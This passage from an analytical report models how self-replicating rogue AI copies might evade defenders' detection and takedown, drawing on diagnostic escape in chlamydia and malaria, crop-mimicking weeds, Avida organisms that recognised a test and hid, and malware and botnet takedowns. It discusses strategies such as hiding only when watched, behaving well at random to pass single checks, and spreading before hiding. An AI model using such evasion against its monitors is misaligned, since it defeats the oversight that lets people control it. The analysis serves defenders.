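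By the same formula, if the cost of pretending fell from 15% to 12%, the upper limit would fall from 56% to 22%. At a cost of about 11%, no penalty would make genuine help the winning strategy. The model doesn't include a shortage of machines and concerns systems under human control, so it doesn't give a takedown rate. But it shows how a modest improvement in technique could defeat an approach that depends on evasion being costly.

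### A design cost that comes back

Working out how to hide may take a lot of effort the first time and very little afterwards. If the work takes one copy F days and n copies share the result, each copy's share of the work is F/n days, which tends to zero as n grows. If a design takes 1,000 days, for example, each copy's share is ten days with 100 copies but less than a minute and a half with a million.

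The strongest reason to expect some cost to last is that defenders adapt too. Boudry notes that a new computer virus may have the advantage for a while, but defenders usually update their software long before it has infected every computer. If a way of hiding works for L days before defenders learn to see through it, the replicators have to repeat the design work every L days. The continuing cost, as a share of the copies' total working time, is then

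F / (nL).

Suppose again that a new design takes 1,000 days of one copy's work, and that it works for 20 days. Fifty copies would have to spend all their time on design. The share would fall to 20% with 250 copies, 5% with 1,000, and 0.5% with 10,000. This assumes that the copies divide the work perfectly and that time spent on design is time not spent copying. Evasion would therefore take the largest share of time in a small population facing detectors that change often. A large population that cooperates would lose very little time, unless changing detectors also force every copy to do more work each day.

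Trying more designs at once speeds up the search, but with diminishing returns. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, testing ten variants per generation instead of one shortens recovery from about 6.2 generations to 3.9. If testing a variant uses as much compute as a generation of learning, recovery takes about 22 units of compute with no search, 12 with one variant per generation and 43 with ten. A replicator that needs to recover quickly might still test ten, but it would have less compute left for copying.

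A replicator may also have trouble finding out which evasion methods work. Copies that defenders remove can't usually report what gave them away, so the others have to guess. In Lo and Zhao's model, when agents improve themselves according to a mistaken test, more search only brings them to the wrong behaviour faster, while their scores on that test keep rising. A replicator in this position could get steadily better at hiding something that defenders weren't looking for, and so incur the evasion cost with little benefit. In the model, the population eventually recovers because individuals that already had the right behaviour outgrow the rest. When the mistake is small, so is their advantage, and the recovery can be extremely slow.

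## Organisms that evolved to escape detection

Bacteria and weeds can't find out what makes them detectable either, but some have evolved to escape detection because the ones that people happened to miss left more descendants.

Organisms that evolved to escape detection match takedown better than drug resistance does. A cancer drug reaches every cell in a tumour, even those the doctor doesn't know about, whereas defenders can take down only the copies they have found. In the same way as these defenders, a doctor who waits for a positive test treats only detected infections, and farmers pull up only the weeds they notice. The trait that spreads helps its carrier go unnoticed, but the treatment or weeding would still work on it.

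The clearest examples are a strain of chlamydia in Sweden and malaria parasites in the Horn of Africa. Both show *diagnostic escape*, in which a variant spreads because the test used to find it no longer detects it. Barnyard grass in rice fields and largemouth bass in fishing lakes fit less closely, since people find the grass by eye and catch the bass with hooks.

### A chlamydia strain that two tests missed

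In 2006, recorded chlamydia cases in Halland, on Sweden's west coast, turned out to have fallen unexpectedly by 25%. According to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, people investigating the drop found a new strain of the bacterium that the local test didn't detect.

The bacterium carries a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. Two widely used tests, from Abbott and Roche, detected one stretch of it. The new strain had lost 377 DNA letters from that stretch, so both tests came back negative. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, detected a different stretch and still worked. People with a false negative result went untreated and could go on infecting others.

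Swedish counties used different chlamydia tests, which created a natural experiment. *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) reports that in the first half of 2004 nearly 8% of tests were positive, whichever kind a county used. By the first half of 2006, the figure had dropped to 6.7% in counties using Abbott or Roche tests but was still 7.8% in those using Becton Dickinson tests. In samples taken from 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007, the new strain made up 20% to 64% of cases in the eight counties whose tests had missed it, and 7% to 19% in the four whose tests had detected it. It probably reached those four mainly through people who had caught it elsewhere.

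The strain is thought to have emerged between 2000 and 2002, and an estimated 8,000 cases escaped detection in 2006. Growing from one infection to about 8,000 takes 13 doublings, or roughly one every four to six months. Herrmann and colleagues compared 48 samples of the strain and found that five of the genes they examined were identical in all of them, which suggests that the strain had spread recently from a single ancestor.

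Laboratories then switched to tests that could detect the strain. Reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*. The increase is well above 8,000, probably in part because the new tests also detected infections left over from earlier years.

After that, the strain became less common. In a study of 5,101 positive samples, its share fell from 56% in 2007 to 6.5% in 2015 in two counties that had used Roche tests, and from 19% to 5.2% in two counties that had used Becton Dickinson tests.

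A strain that spreads as well as its rivals should keep its share once tests detect them all equally. Mixing between counties could have evened out the shares, but it doesn't easily explain why the strain's share ended up below 7% in both pairs of counties, when 7% was the lowest share in any county in the earlier survey. So the strain may well have been inherently worse at spreading than its rivals.

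The rate of decline gives a rough idea of its size. The ratio of new-strain infections to other infections fell by about 30% a year in the Roche counties and 17% a year in the others. In the two-variant model, if the total number of infections is steady and both kinds of infection end at the same rate, the ratio shrinks at c times that rate. If infections lasted a year on average, c would be between about 0.18 and 0.36.

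The true cost could be much lower, because other things may have reduced the strain's share. The strain was very rare outside Sweden, so infections caught abroad would have diluted it. Herrmann and colleagues also found that, in the Becton Dickinson counties, it made up 19% of cases at youth clinics but only 9% at gynaecology clinics. If its carriers were tested more often than average, working tests would have cleared it faster than they cleared other strains, even if it spread just as well.

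The strain doesn't seem to have evolved to overcome the problem. Samples from 2015 had the same genetic profile as those from 2006 to 2009. But the profile covers only a few genes, so it can't rule out the kind of compensation seen in streptomycin-resistant bacteria.

There is also little sign of competitive release. More than 90% of the people tested didn't have chlamydia, so the new strain probably had plenty of people to infect. It could spread because nobody was treating it, whether or not treatment of the other strains left it more people to infect.

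A second chlamydia variant escaped a different test in 2019, first in Finland. This time a change to a single DNA letter was probably enough to prevent detection. *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* reports that the variant was already widespread in Norway, where laboratories using the affected test handled about half of all chlamydia samples. These laboratories quickly added a second test with a different genetic target.

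### Malaria parasites without the protein that tests detect

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2, *pfhrp2*, but a similar protein, HRP3, can still produce a positive result. Parasites that have also lost the *pfhrp3* gene are the hardest for these tests to detect. A health worker who relies on the test may send an infected patient home untreated, and mosquitoes can then pass the parasites on.

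*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that these parasites were circulating in Ethiopia before HRP2 tests were in widespread use. The tests therefore didn't create the parasites, but they seem to have helped them spread. For *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021), Feleke, Reichert and colleagues enrolled 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities in three regions in 2017 and 2018. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of *pfhrp2* deletions, with regional figures ranging from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to change tests when the figure passes 5%.

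The parasites' DNA supports the idea that testing drove the spread. Sexual reproduction shuffles DNA, so a long identical stretch around a mutation suggests that the mutation spread recently and fast. Feleke and colleagues found such a stretch around the *pfhrp2* deletion and concluded that it had spread from a single origin. The *pfhrp3* deletions looked older and had probably arisen several times.

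Some places are much worse affected. Iriart, Menard and colleagues (2020) report in *Misdiagnosis of imported falciparum malaria from African areas* that rapid tests failed to detect HRP2 in 66 of 79 confirmed infections in Djibouti in 2019. More recently, *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* reports that a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections in the Ethiopian town of Mizan Aman, and that 27 of the 29 lacked both genes. These are small samples from single places, so they don't give national rates.

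### What the missing genes cost the parasite

Malaria is the only one of the four cases with a directly measured cost of evasion. Researchers deleted either *pfhrp2* alone or both genes in a parasite from Malawi, then grew edited and unedited parasites together. In each cycle of multiplication, which takes about two days, parasites missing only *pfhrp2* declined by 8.7% relative to unedited ones, and those missing both genes declined by 11.3%. At the 8.7% rate, parasites without *pfhrp2* would fall from half of a mixed population to about a fifth in a month.

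Earlier models had suggested that parasites with a cost this high would not spread. The researchers pointed out that both findings could hold if infections are short, because the unedited parasites would have less time to outgrow the edited ones within a patient. However, *pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 Gene Deletions That Affect Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests* cites an analysis of laboratory crosses that found no cost.

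Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, estimated the fitness disadvantage from field data instead, by fitting a model of malaria transmission to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia. In the best fit, parasites without *pfhrp2* contributed 3.6% less to new infections each day than ordinary parasites did. The laboratory figure measures a different quantity, growth in blood, and leaves out the mosquito stage. Watson and colleagues warn that their estimate is based on only a few surveys.

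Even the higher figure would do little to stop the deletion from spreading. Watson and colleagues estimated that HRP3 still produces a positive test in about a quarter of infections where only *pfhrp2* is missing. If patients were treated only after a positive test, the evasion benefit e would be 0.75. With a cost of 3.6%, the break-even formula implies that the deletion spreads once testing and treatment end more than about one ordinary infection for every 20 that end in other ways. If the laboratory cost of 8.7% applied to transmission, the threshold would be only about one for every eight.

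The deletions haven't taken over everywhere, partly because real health systems are less consistent than this calculation assumes. Some clinics use microscopes or other tests, and some patients get treatment despite a negative result.

Another reason is that a patient can carry several strains at once. In Watson and colleagues' model, an HRP2 test misses an infection only if all the parasites in it lack *pfhrp2*. Any ordinary parasites turn the test positive, and the treatment then kills both kinds. Mixed infections are more common where malaria is common. This helps explain why the model predicts slow spread in the parts of Central and West Africa with the most malaria, where missed cases would take more than 40 years to rise from 1% to 5%. In about 20 other countries, most regions would reach 5% within six years if they used only HRP2 tests.

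So ordinary parasites can hold back hidden ones by exposing them to detection, even if the two don't compete for anything. The nearest equivalent for replicators is a case in which investigators looking into suspicious login attempts found two infections on a Dutch router. A hidden copy that shares a machine with a conspicuous one risks being found the same way.

The deletions may also have advantages unrelated to testing, since they are common in South America, where doctors have rarely relied on rapid tests to decide on treatment. Feleke and colleagues suggest that parasites without these genes might cause milder illness, so that fewer patients seek care, though they found no evidence of this in their own limited data. If it's true, the deletions also help the parasites evade detection by giving people less reason to look for them.

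### Eritrea changes its test

Eritrea began using rapid malaria tests in 2006. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports that in 2016, 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another had parasites without *pfhrp2*. Eritrea stopped using HRP2 tests as its main method of diagnosis that year. The change was difficult because no approved alternative could both replace HRP2 and distinguish between the two main malaria parasites. Eritrea's final two-step procedure wasn't in place until 2018.

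*Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports the first follow-up survey, from 2019, in which 9.4% of 715 samples lacked *pfhrp2*. The drop from 81% and 42% may not reflect a real decline, because the samples came from nine other health facilities. The researchers had planned to return to the original two hospitals but got no samples there because too few patients came. They also suspect that the earlier survey had caught a local outbreak.

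Gash Barka is the only zone with an earlier survey, and the share there fell from 10.8% in 2013–14 to 6.4% in 2019. This decline is more believable, although differences in sampling and laboratory methods could still explain it.

The estimated fitness cost also makes a rapid collapse unlikely. If infections lasted six months on average, a cost of 3.6% would reduce the evasive parasites' share from 81% to about 77% in three years, and a cost of 11.3% would reduce it to about 68%. Ordinary parasites may be becoming more common again in Eritrea, but the drop from 81% to 9% must mostly reflect where the researchers sampled.

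### A weed that looks like rice

Barnyard grass is a common weed of rice fields. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand. In *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the biologist Kenneth Olsen says that "any weeds that stick out are easily detected and removed". In some fields, the weed's shoots now grow more upright than those of its relatives, and it looks like rice when young. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes this as a rare case of mimicry in which humans act as the predator.

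Olsen and researchers in China compared the genomes of rice-like and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin. The rice-like plants evolved from a relatively small number of ordinary ones about 1,000 years ago. Selection acted on stretches of DNA containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. This change looks much more complicated than the loss of one piece of DNA in chlamydia, although selection may not have acted on all 87 genes.

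The plant resembles rice as a seedling. If farmers did most of their weeding at that stage, it needed to look like rice for only part of its life. Similarly, a replicator could save effort by hiding only when someone is watching.

None of these accounts measures how much evasion handicaps an organism. Ordinary barnyard grass still exists, as one would expect if looking like rice is a handicap where nobody weeds, but the two forms could also persist because they grow in different places. The accounts also do not describe what happens to the rice-like form after hand weeding stops.

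### Fish that ignore the bait

*Differences in the Metabolic Rates of Exploited and Unexploited Fish Populations* points out that angling, unlike netting, requires the fish to attack the bait. Anglers might therefore remove the bold, active fish and leave the timid ones. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a replicator that hides by doing less.

*Highlights in Applied Evolutionary Biology* (2013) summarises an experiment by Sutter, Suski and colleagues (2012) on male largemouth bass from two lines, one bred for three generations to be easy to catch and the other to be hard to catch. The males more vulnerable to angling were more aggressive, cared for their young more intensively, and had higher reproductive fitness. The researchers concluded that anglers take the fish with the most potential to reproduce.

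Aggression probably helps a male fish guard his young, but it also makes him more likely to attack a lure. If so, males can't easily become less likely to attack lures without also becoming worse at guarding their young.

The experiment shows what happens when people breed fish for catchability, but the evidence that anglers have changed wild fish is weaker. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing* describes clear evidence of behavioural evolution as limited. *Does Angling Technique Selectively Target Fishes Based on Their Behavioural Type?* reports that bold fish aren't always the ones caught, because the effect of boldness depends on the species, its life stage and the fishing method.

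The best field comparison comes from lakes where part of the water has been closed to fishing for more than 70 years. *Freshwater protected areas can preserve high-performance phenotypes* reports that bass in the closed areas were easier to catch than bass in the open areas. They also had 13% more aerobic scope, the extra energy a fish can use beyond what it needs at rest. This fits the idea that fishing removes the most active fish. Some of the difference in catch rates could also be learned, since fish that have escaped a hook may become warier.

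### Cost, recovery and competition

| Case | How people detect it | How it escapes | How fast it spread | Cost of escaping | What followed a change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia in Sweden | Tests for a stretch of DNA | That stretch is missing | Up to 64% of a county's cases in about five years | Not measured, but its later decline suggests one | Share fell from 56% to 6.5% in eight years |
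| Malaria in the Horn of Africa | Tests for a protein | The gene for the protein is missing | 81% of cases at one Eritrean hospital ten years after tests arrived | 8.7% per two-day cycle in the laboratory, 3.6% in a model fitted to surveys | Probably a modest fall in Eritrea |
| Barnyard grass | By eye, while weeding | Seedlings resemble rice | Evolved about 1,000 years ago | Not measured | Not reported |
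| Largemouth bass | Baited hooks | Less aggressive, harder to catch | Three generations of deliberate breeding, unclear in the wild | Less parental care and lower reproductive fitness | Not reported, but bass in unfished waters are easier to catch |

Evasion seems to have put the organism at a disadvantage in at least two of the four cases, and probably in chlamydia too. The disadvantage may be larger when people detect the organism by something it needs. The chlamydia strain lost a piece of DNA that it could evidently live without, while bass have to give up some of the behaviour that makes them good parents. The rough estimates for replicators fit this pattern, since changing a program's appearance is a much smaller disadvantage than cutting back on copying. Four cases are too few to establish this, and malaria is hard to place because biologists don't fully understand what HRP2 does for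 the parasite.

Detectable types clearly regained ground only in Sweden, and they did so slowly. The new strain doubled every four to six months while it was spreading, but as it declined, its ratio to other strains took about two years to halve in the former Roche counties and nearly four in the Becton Dickinson counties. In the two-variant model, evasive copies also spread much faster under heavy takedown than they decline during a pause.

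The new tests probably caused most of the strain's decline in Sweden. They ended its main advantage and led to treatment for thousands of people who carried it. Any disadvantage that came with evading the old tests could then reduce its share further. The new tests could also explain why the strain declined in the Becton Dickinson counties, which did not change their test, because fewer people would have been bringing it in from neighbouring counties that had changed theirs.

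In the laboratory, ordinary malaria parasites clearly outgrew the edited ones when they shared the same blood, but none of the field evidence shows detectable types suppressing evasive ones by using up something both needed. A fall in the evasive types' share isn't evidence of this, since shares change whether or not the two types compete. Health authorities changed the test, and no one tried leaving some detectable infections untreated to hold back the evasive ones, as adaptive therapy does with tumours.

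### Limits of the comparison with software

The Swedish strain escaped detection through a single chance deletion in a DNA sequence that two companies' tests both targeted. A replicator that could redesign itself would not have to wait for a chance mutation.

Defenders of computers can also respond faster. The Swedish tests missed the strain for about five years, and Eritrea took two years to choose a replacement test and had to retrain its health workers. A security company can often release a new detection rule in hours. The biological cases are therefore little guide to how long a replicator's way of hiding would keep working.

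In the two disease cases, detection depended mostly on a single test, so one change could give a variant nearly complete protection. A rogue AI would find it harder to escape defenders who look for several independent signs, such as network traffic and processor use. It would gain less from evasion than a parasite facing one test, and the cost of evasion might be higher if hiding each sign required a separate change.

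The measured costs don't carry over either. A malaria parasite's loss of 8.7% per cycle comes from its biology, so it is no reason to expect a similar loss in a program.

These cases are also well known because evasion succeeded and someone eventually noticed. Mutants that escaped a test but spread too poorly to survive would have left little trace, so the known cases probably understate how much evasion usually hinders spread. Variants that nobody has noticed are also missing. The Swedish strain was discovered after case numbers dropped sharply, and other counties were already using a test that could detect it. If it had spread more slowly and every county had used the test that missed it, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

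## Malware and digital organisms under removal

In a simulation of evolution, a researcher can choose exactly which organisms to remove and then see which ones are left, whereas the malaria and chlamydia tests were not set up as experiments on evasion. One well-known case comes from Avida, a system created in 1993 in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a simulated world. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, computer viruses directly inspired this field of research.

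### Digital organisms that recognised a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran their code faster, so they copied themselves faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to separate this advantage from the ability to withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

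Copying rates stayed flat at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, whereas the organisms' normal environment supplied random ones. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them, but they still copied quickly back in the population.

The organisms hid only while being tested, which probably reduced their reproduction very little. Stopping in an isolated test lost an organism no offspring in the real population, so the main disadvantage was the time spent running the few instructions that recognised the test inputs. Nobody measured that disadvantage, but if it was close to zero, even rare tests would favour organisms that hid.

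Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in normal life, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could still benefit from the task afterwards.

Hiding now noticeably slowed an organism's replication. Suppose, for illustration, that a task makes an organism copy itself 20% faster. An organism that does the task half the time copies itself only 10% faster on average, which is about 8% slower than one that always does it. But an organism that always does the task never passes the test, so doing it half the time is the better strategy.

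Hiding at random worked because each mutant faced only one test, and its descendants weren't tested again unless they had new mutations. A copy that behaves conspicuously half the time would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent checks.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could then avoid deletion only by giving up the faster copying it had been hiding.

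The anecdote includes no figures, and Ofria could observe every birth, which nobody defending the internet can do. Ofria removed organisms for copying quickly, whereas defenders also look for other signs, some of which may be easy for a replicator to hide.

### Spreading first and hiding later

People who write malware can plan when to hide. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) models an attacker with two variants of the same program. One spreads from every machine it infects and is visible through its traffic, while the other never spreads, so defenders can't see it. Both do damage on the machines they occupy.

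In the model, machines meet at random. Defenders can't tell which machines are infected and have no repair to offer, but they can notice unusual traffic. The attacker directly controls only a small, fixed group of machines, which can install either variant on the uninfected machines they meet. The attacker chooses the mix to maximise

∫₀ᵀ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt

Z is the share of machines with the spreading variant, and P is the share with the hidden one. The function f gives the damage done, which rises more slowly as infections accumulate. The function g gives the penalty for being visible, which rises faster the more visible the attack is. T is a fixed end date.

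The attacker's best plan switches variants at most once, installing only the spreading variant before the switch and only the hidden one after it. A likely reason is that an early spreader has time to produce many descendants, while a late one finds fewer uninfected machines and has less time to use them. Eshghi and colleagues point out that this result wasn't obvious in advance, because early spreaders are also visible for the longest time.

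In the simulations, the faster the spreading variant was, the earlier the attacker should switch to the hiding variant. If the attacker could silence spreaders later, the attacker did better by letting them spread for longer. The best fixed mixture of the two variants typically did about 10% worse than switching from spreading to hiding.

A single switch was also best in a version where defenders respond to visible traffic by restricting contact between all machines. Visible copies trigger these restrictions, which slow the spread of both visible and hidden copies.

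In this model, as in the two-variant model, hiding is more advantageous when free machines are scarce. But the hidden variant here makes no copies, so c is 1, and the break-even formula implies that it can never displace the other variant, however heavy the takedown. It persists only because the attacker keeps installing it. The model therefore describes what a planner would choose, which may differ from what selection among the copies would produce.

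Real attackers don't always follow the model's order. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the designers of Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage centrifuges, worried that it had not spread enough, so they released a second version that spread faster but ran a greater risk of discovery. Defenders found it after it had spread outside its target area. By contrast, the spying program Regin had been running for about six years when it came to light in 2014. The model fits Stuxnet's designers poorly because they wanted to reach a particular target rather than as many machines as possible, but they still faced the trade-off between spreading and staying hidden.

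### Whether quieter mining malware did better

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers leave unusually good records, because many mining pools publish what they pay each account. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and grouped the mining programs into campaigns. They found that pools had paid about $58 million in total to 2,235 campaigns that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The table shows how common three ways of hiding were among campaigns at different levels of earnings.

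| Monero earned | Campaigns | Disguised the pool's address | Worked through an intermediary | Disguised the program | Active for four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 5.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 53.3% |

Campaigns that earned more lasted longer and were more likely to disguise the address of their mining pool. But these figures can't show whether campaigns that disguised the address lasted longer, because they relate each trait only to earnings. Disguising the program was the most common of the three methods and had no clear connection with earnings.

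The connection between disguised addresses and earnings is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 26.7% in the top group is only four campaigns. The researchers treated a shared disguised address as a sign that samples belonged to the same campaign, so a campaign that used one would tend to look bigger than an equally large campaign whose parts they couldn't connect. Shared disguised addresses link much of the most profitable campaign, which earned about $20 million.

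The data also can't separate the effect of stealth from that of the operator's skill. Someone who is good at hiding is probably also good at infecting computers and keeping software up to date, and updates seem to have mattered a lot. Monero changed its mining algorithm three times during the study, and each time operators had to update their programs to keep earning. Only 28% of campaigns were still active after the change in April 2018, and 11% after the one in October. These changes affected hidden and conspicuous campaigns alike, so they would count as turnover in the two-variant model. Researchers would need something like matched campaigns run by the same operator, with and without stealth, to isolate its effect.

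The methods in the table also cost little. The table doesn't include mining programs that give up income by running only when the owner isn't using the computer. The best sign of a costly trade-off comes from underground forums, where users recommended keeping a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) below 2,000 machines to balance income against how long the botnet survives.

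The most profitable campaign had two banned accounts, which had connected to the pool from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. If each address was one machine, following that advice and staying at 2,000 would have meant giving up about 63% and 75% of the machines, respectively. Operators can hide a botnet's size behind an intermediary with a much smaller loss, so the advice mainly affects those who don't use one. The pool banned only accounts with many connections, so it mainly removed conspicuous campaigns, as the argument about takedown assumes.

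### What happened after botnet takedowns

Police and security companies usually attack a botnet through the servers that control it rather than deleting copies one at a time. They may seize the servers, arrest the operators, or redirect infected machines to servers that defenders run (sinkholing). In *Marked for Disruption* (2021), Ife, Shen and colleagues studied three malware operations that the authorities targeted in late 2015. They used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products, sampled one day a week for a year.

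| Malware | How easily scanners recognised it | Action against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dridex | Easily | Sinkholing for 60 days and cleaning of infected machines | Activity grew until the end of February 2016, then declined |
| Upatre | Fairly easily | Arrests and seizures aimed at Dyre, which Upatre installed | Activity fell sharply over several weeks |
| Dorkbot | Least easily | Sinkholing and seizures | A brief fall, with no visible long-term effect |

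Dorkbot fits the idea that evasive malware survives takedown better. Its operators replaced almost all of its files every week, which probably made it harder to recognise. But Dridex was easy to recognise and still grew while the authorities acted against it. Ife and colleagues suggest that its operators may have switched to backup servers, or that the servers delivering Dridex weren't the ones the authorities had redirected. Differences in the action taken could explain these results as well as differences in stealth.

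Of the three, Upatre came closest to not recovering. The number of server addresses it used was still trending downwards when the data ended in September 2016. It hadn't disappeared, though. From April it used more web addresses and relied on a new set of servers. Ife and colleagues also cite earlier research on spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that seizures had the longest-lasting effects.

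Emotet did come back after a takedown. It spread mainly by email, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) describes how authorities from eight countries took over its control servers in January 2021 and sent out an update that made Emotet uninstall itself on a set date. Other malware distributors, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, then took over its business for a while. This resembles competitive release, although the resource freed up was criminal customers and not necessarily machines.

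In November 2021, computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began installing Emotet again, even though malware sometimes removes its competitors. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues noted that TrickBot had survived an October 2020 attempt to disrupt it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that the new Emotet was initially small and depended on TrickBot for its first machines.

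Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* reports that in 2019 Emotet averaged about 40,000 active machines a day and had more than 300 control servers in a month. In the roughly four months after its return, it had about 130,000 machines in total, but the daily number was still below the earlier level. It used about 200 control servers over those months, and the average server was active for 29 days, down from 38. Check Point's *Malware Spotlight* reports a faster recovery, with activity at least half its January 2021 level by the end of that year. The two companies measured different things, so both accounts may be right.

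The operators had also changed the program. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emotet Returns* reports that Emotet's traffic looked much as before, except that messages to the control servers now travelled over an encrypted connection. But the new Emotet was simpler in one respect. Up to 80% of the old control servers had been infected machines that relayed messages, and Black Lotus Labs saw no sign of these after the return.

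Boyarchuk and colleagues examined how Emotet got onto computers in the first half of 2022. In 19,791 samples, they found 139 sequences of programs leading to infection, but the four most common made up about 80% of the samples. More complicated sequences were rarer. That would make sense if elaborate concealment has drawbacks, for instance because every extra step can fail, but the operators may have found that the simple sequences worked well enough.

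*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police seizures of websites that sell attacks in which a flood of traffic knocks a target offline. These sites aren't replicators, but they compete for customers, and police targeted the most prominent ones. Police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest services in December 2022, and another 13 domains in May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and all of those in the second wave returned, after a median of two.

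The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, for about six weeks at most, and the second wave had little effect. Other services had probably picked up much of the business, because attacks returned to normal even though the largest sites had lost most of their visitors. This would be competitive release in favour of sites too small or inconspicuous for police to target first, but it is only an inference, since visitor numbers don't record who sold the attacks.

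Estimates like these depend heavily on what researchers count. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one measure of traffic fell to 22.5% of its earlier level after police seized 15 such sites in December 2018. The researchers found no significant fall when they applied a more reliable filter to one type of attack traffic.

### Selection, redesign or missing data

Malware that survives takedowns may be more evasive because the takedowns removed the less evasive malware. Its operators may also have redesigned it, or researchers may know more about the malware that lasted.

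Redesign best explains how Emotet changed. The uninstall update removed copies regardless of how well they hid, and the operators restarted the botnet with a new version. Selection among surviving copies therefore had little to do with the newly encrypted traffic.

Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite*, reports that the authorities seized the infrastructure of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked television boxes, in March 2026. A new version had been running since February, and it kept the addresses of its control servers where they were harder to seize. The March seizure can't have selected for this earlier change, although the operators may have expected something like it.

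Operators can also start again if they still have the source code. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server that held the Moobot botnet's code and records of active attacks, two years after a court-authorised operation disrupted the botnet.

Some malware survives for reasons other than stealth, so a long life doesn't prove that it hides well. Sality had been running since at least 2003 when authorities disrupted it in August 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to its structure. Infected machines communicated directly with one another, so there was no central server for police to seize. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that defenders eventually used this structure to cut off more than 15,000 machines.

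None of these records clearly shows selection among copies. To show it, researchers would have to find hidden and conspicuous versions in the same botnet before a takedown, then see the hidden share grow afterward without anyone releasing a new version. Ife and colleagues counted all versions of each malware family together, so their data can't show this. Dorkbot was already changing its files and rotating its servers before the takedown, so the takedown didn't create that behavior.

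Missing data could make stealth look more successful than it is. The mining study generally counted a program as malware only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous campaigns and 100 hidden ones, and 10 in each group are highly profitable. If researchers find all the conspicuous campaigns and all the highly profitable hidden ones, but only a tenth of the other hidden ones, they will know of 19 hidden campaigns, 10 of them highly profitable. Hidden campaigns would then seem about five times as likely to succeed, even though hiding made no difference.

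The bias can also run the other way if the most successful hidden campaigns are never found. Ife and colleagues reduced the problem by waiting three to four years before classifying their files, which gave antivirus companies time to recognise more of them, but files that nobody ever recognised are still missing from the data.

The main limit of the malware evidence is that people designed the malware. They could weigh income or speed against the risk of discovery, which makes the trade-off easier to see than it would be under unguided selection. But their choices depended on what they knew and expected, so the records don't show whether selection alone would reach the same balance, or how quickly. In the Avida case, where selection was unguided, the organisms evolved a way of hiding that put them at almost no disadvantage.

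## What the cost of evasion implies for takedown strategy

Heavier takedown helps hidden copies that already exist by removing their competitors, but it also leaves fewer copies overall, so a new way of hiding has fewer chances to arise. The evasion cost matters mainly for the first effect. While rogue copies are still few, the second effect is probably much larger, so it would be a mistake for defenders to hold back to preserve competition.

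### Fewer copies, fewer new hidden variants

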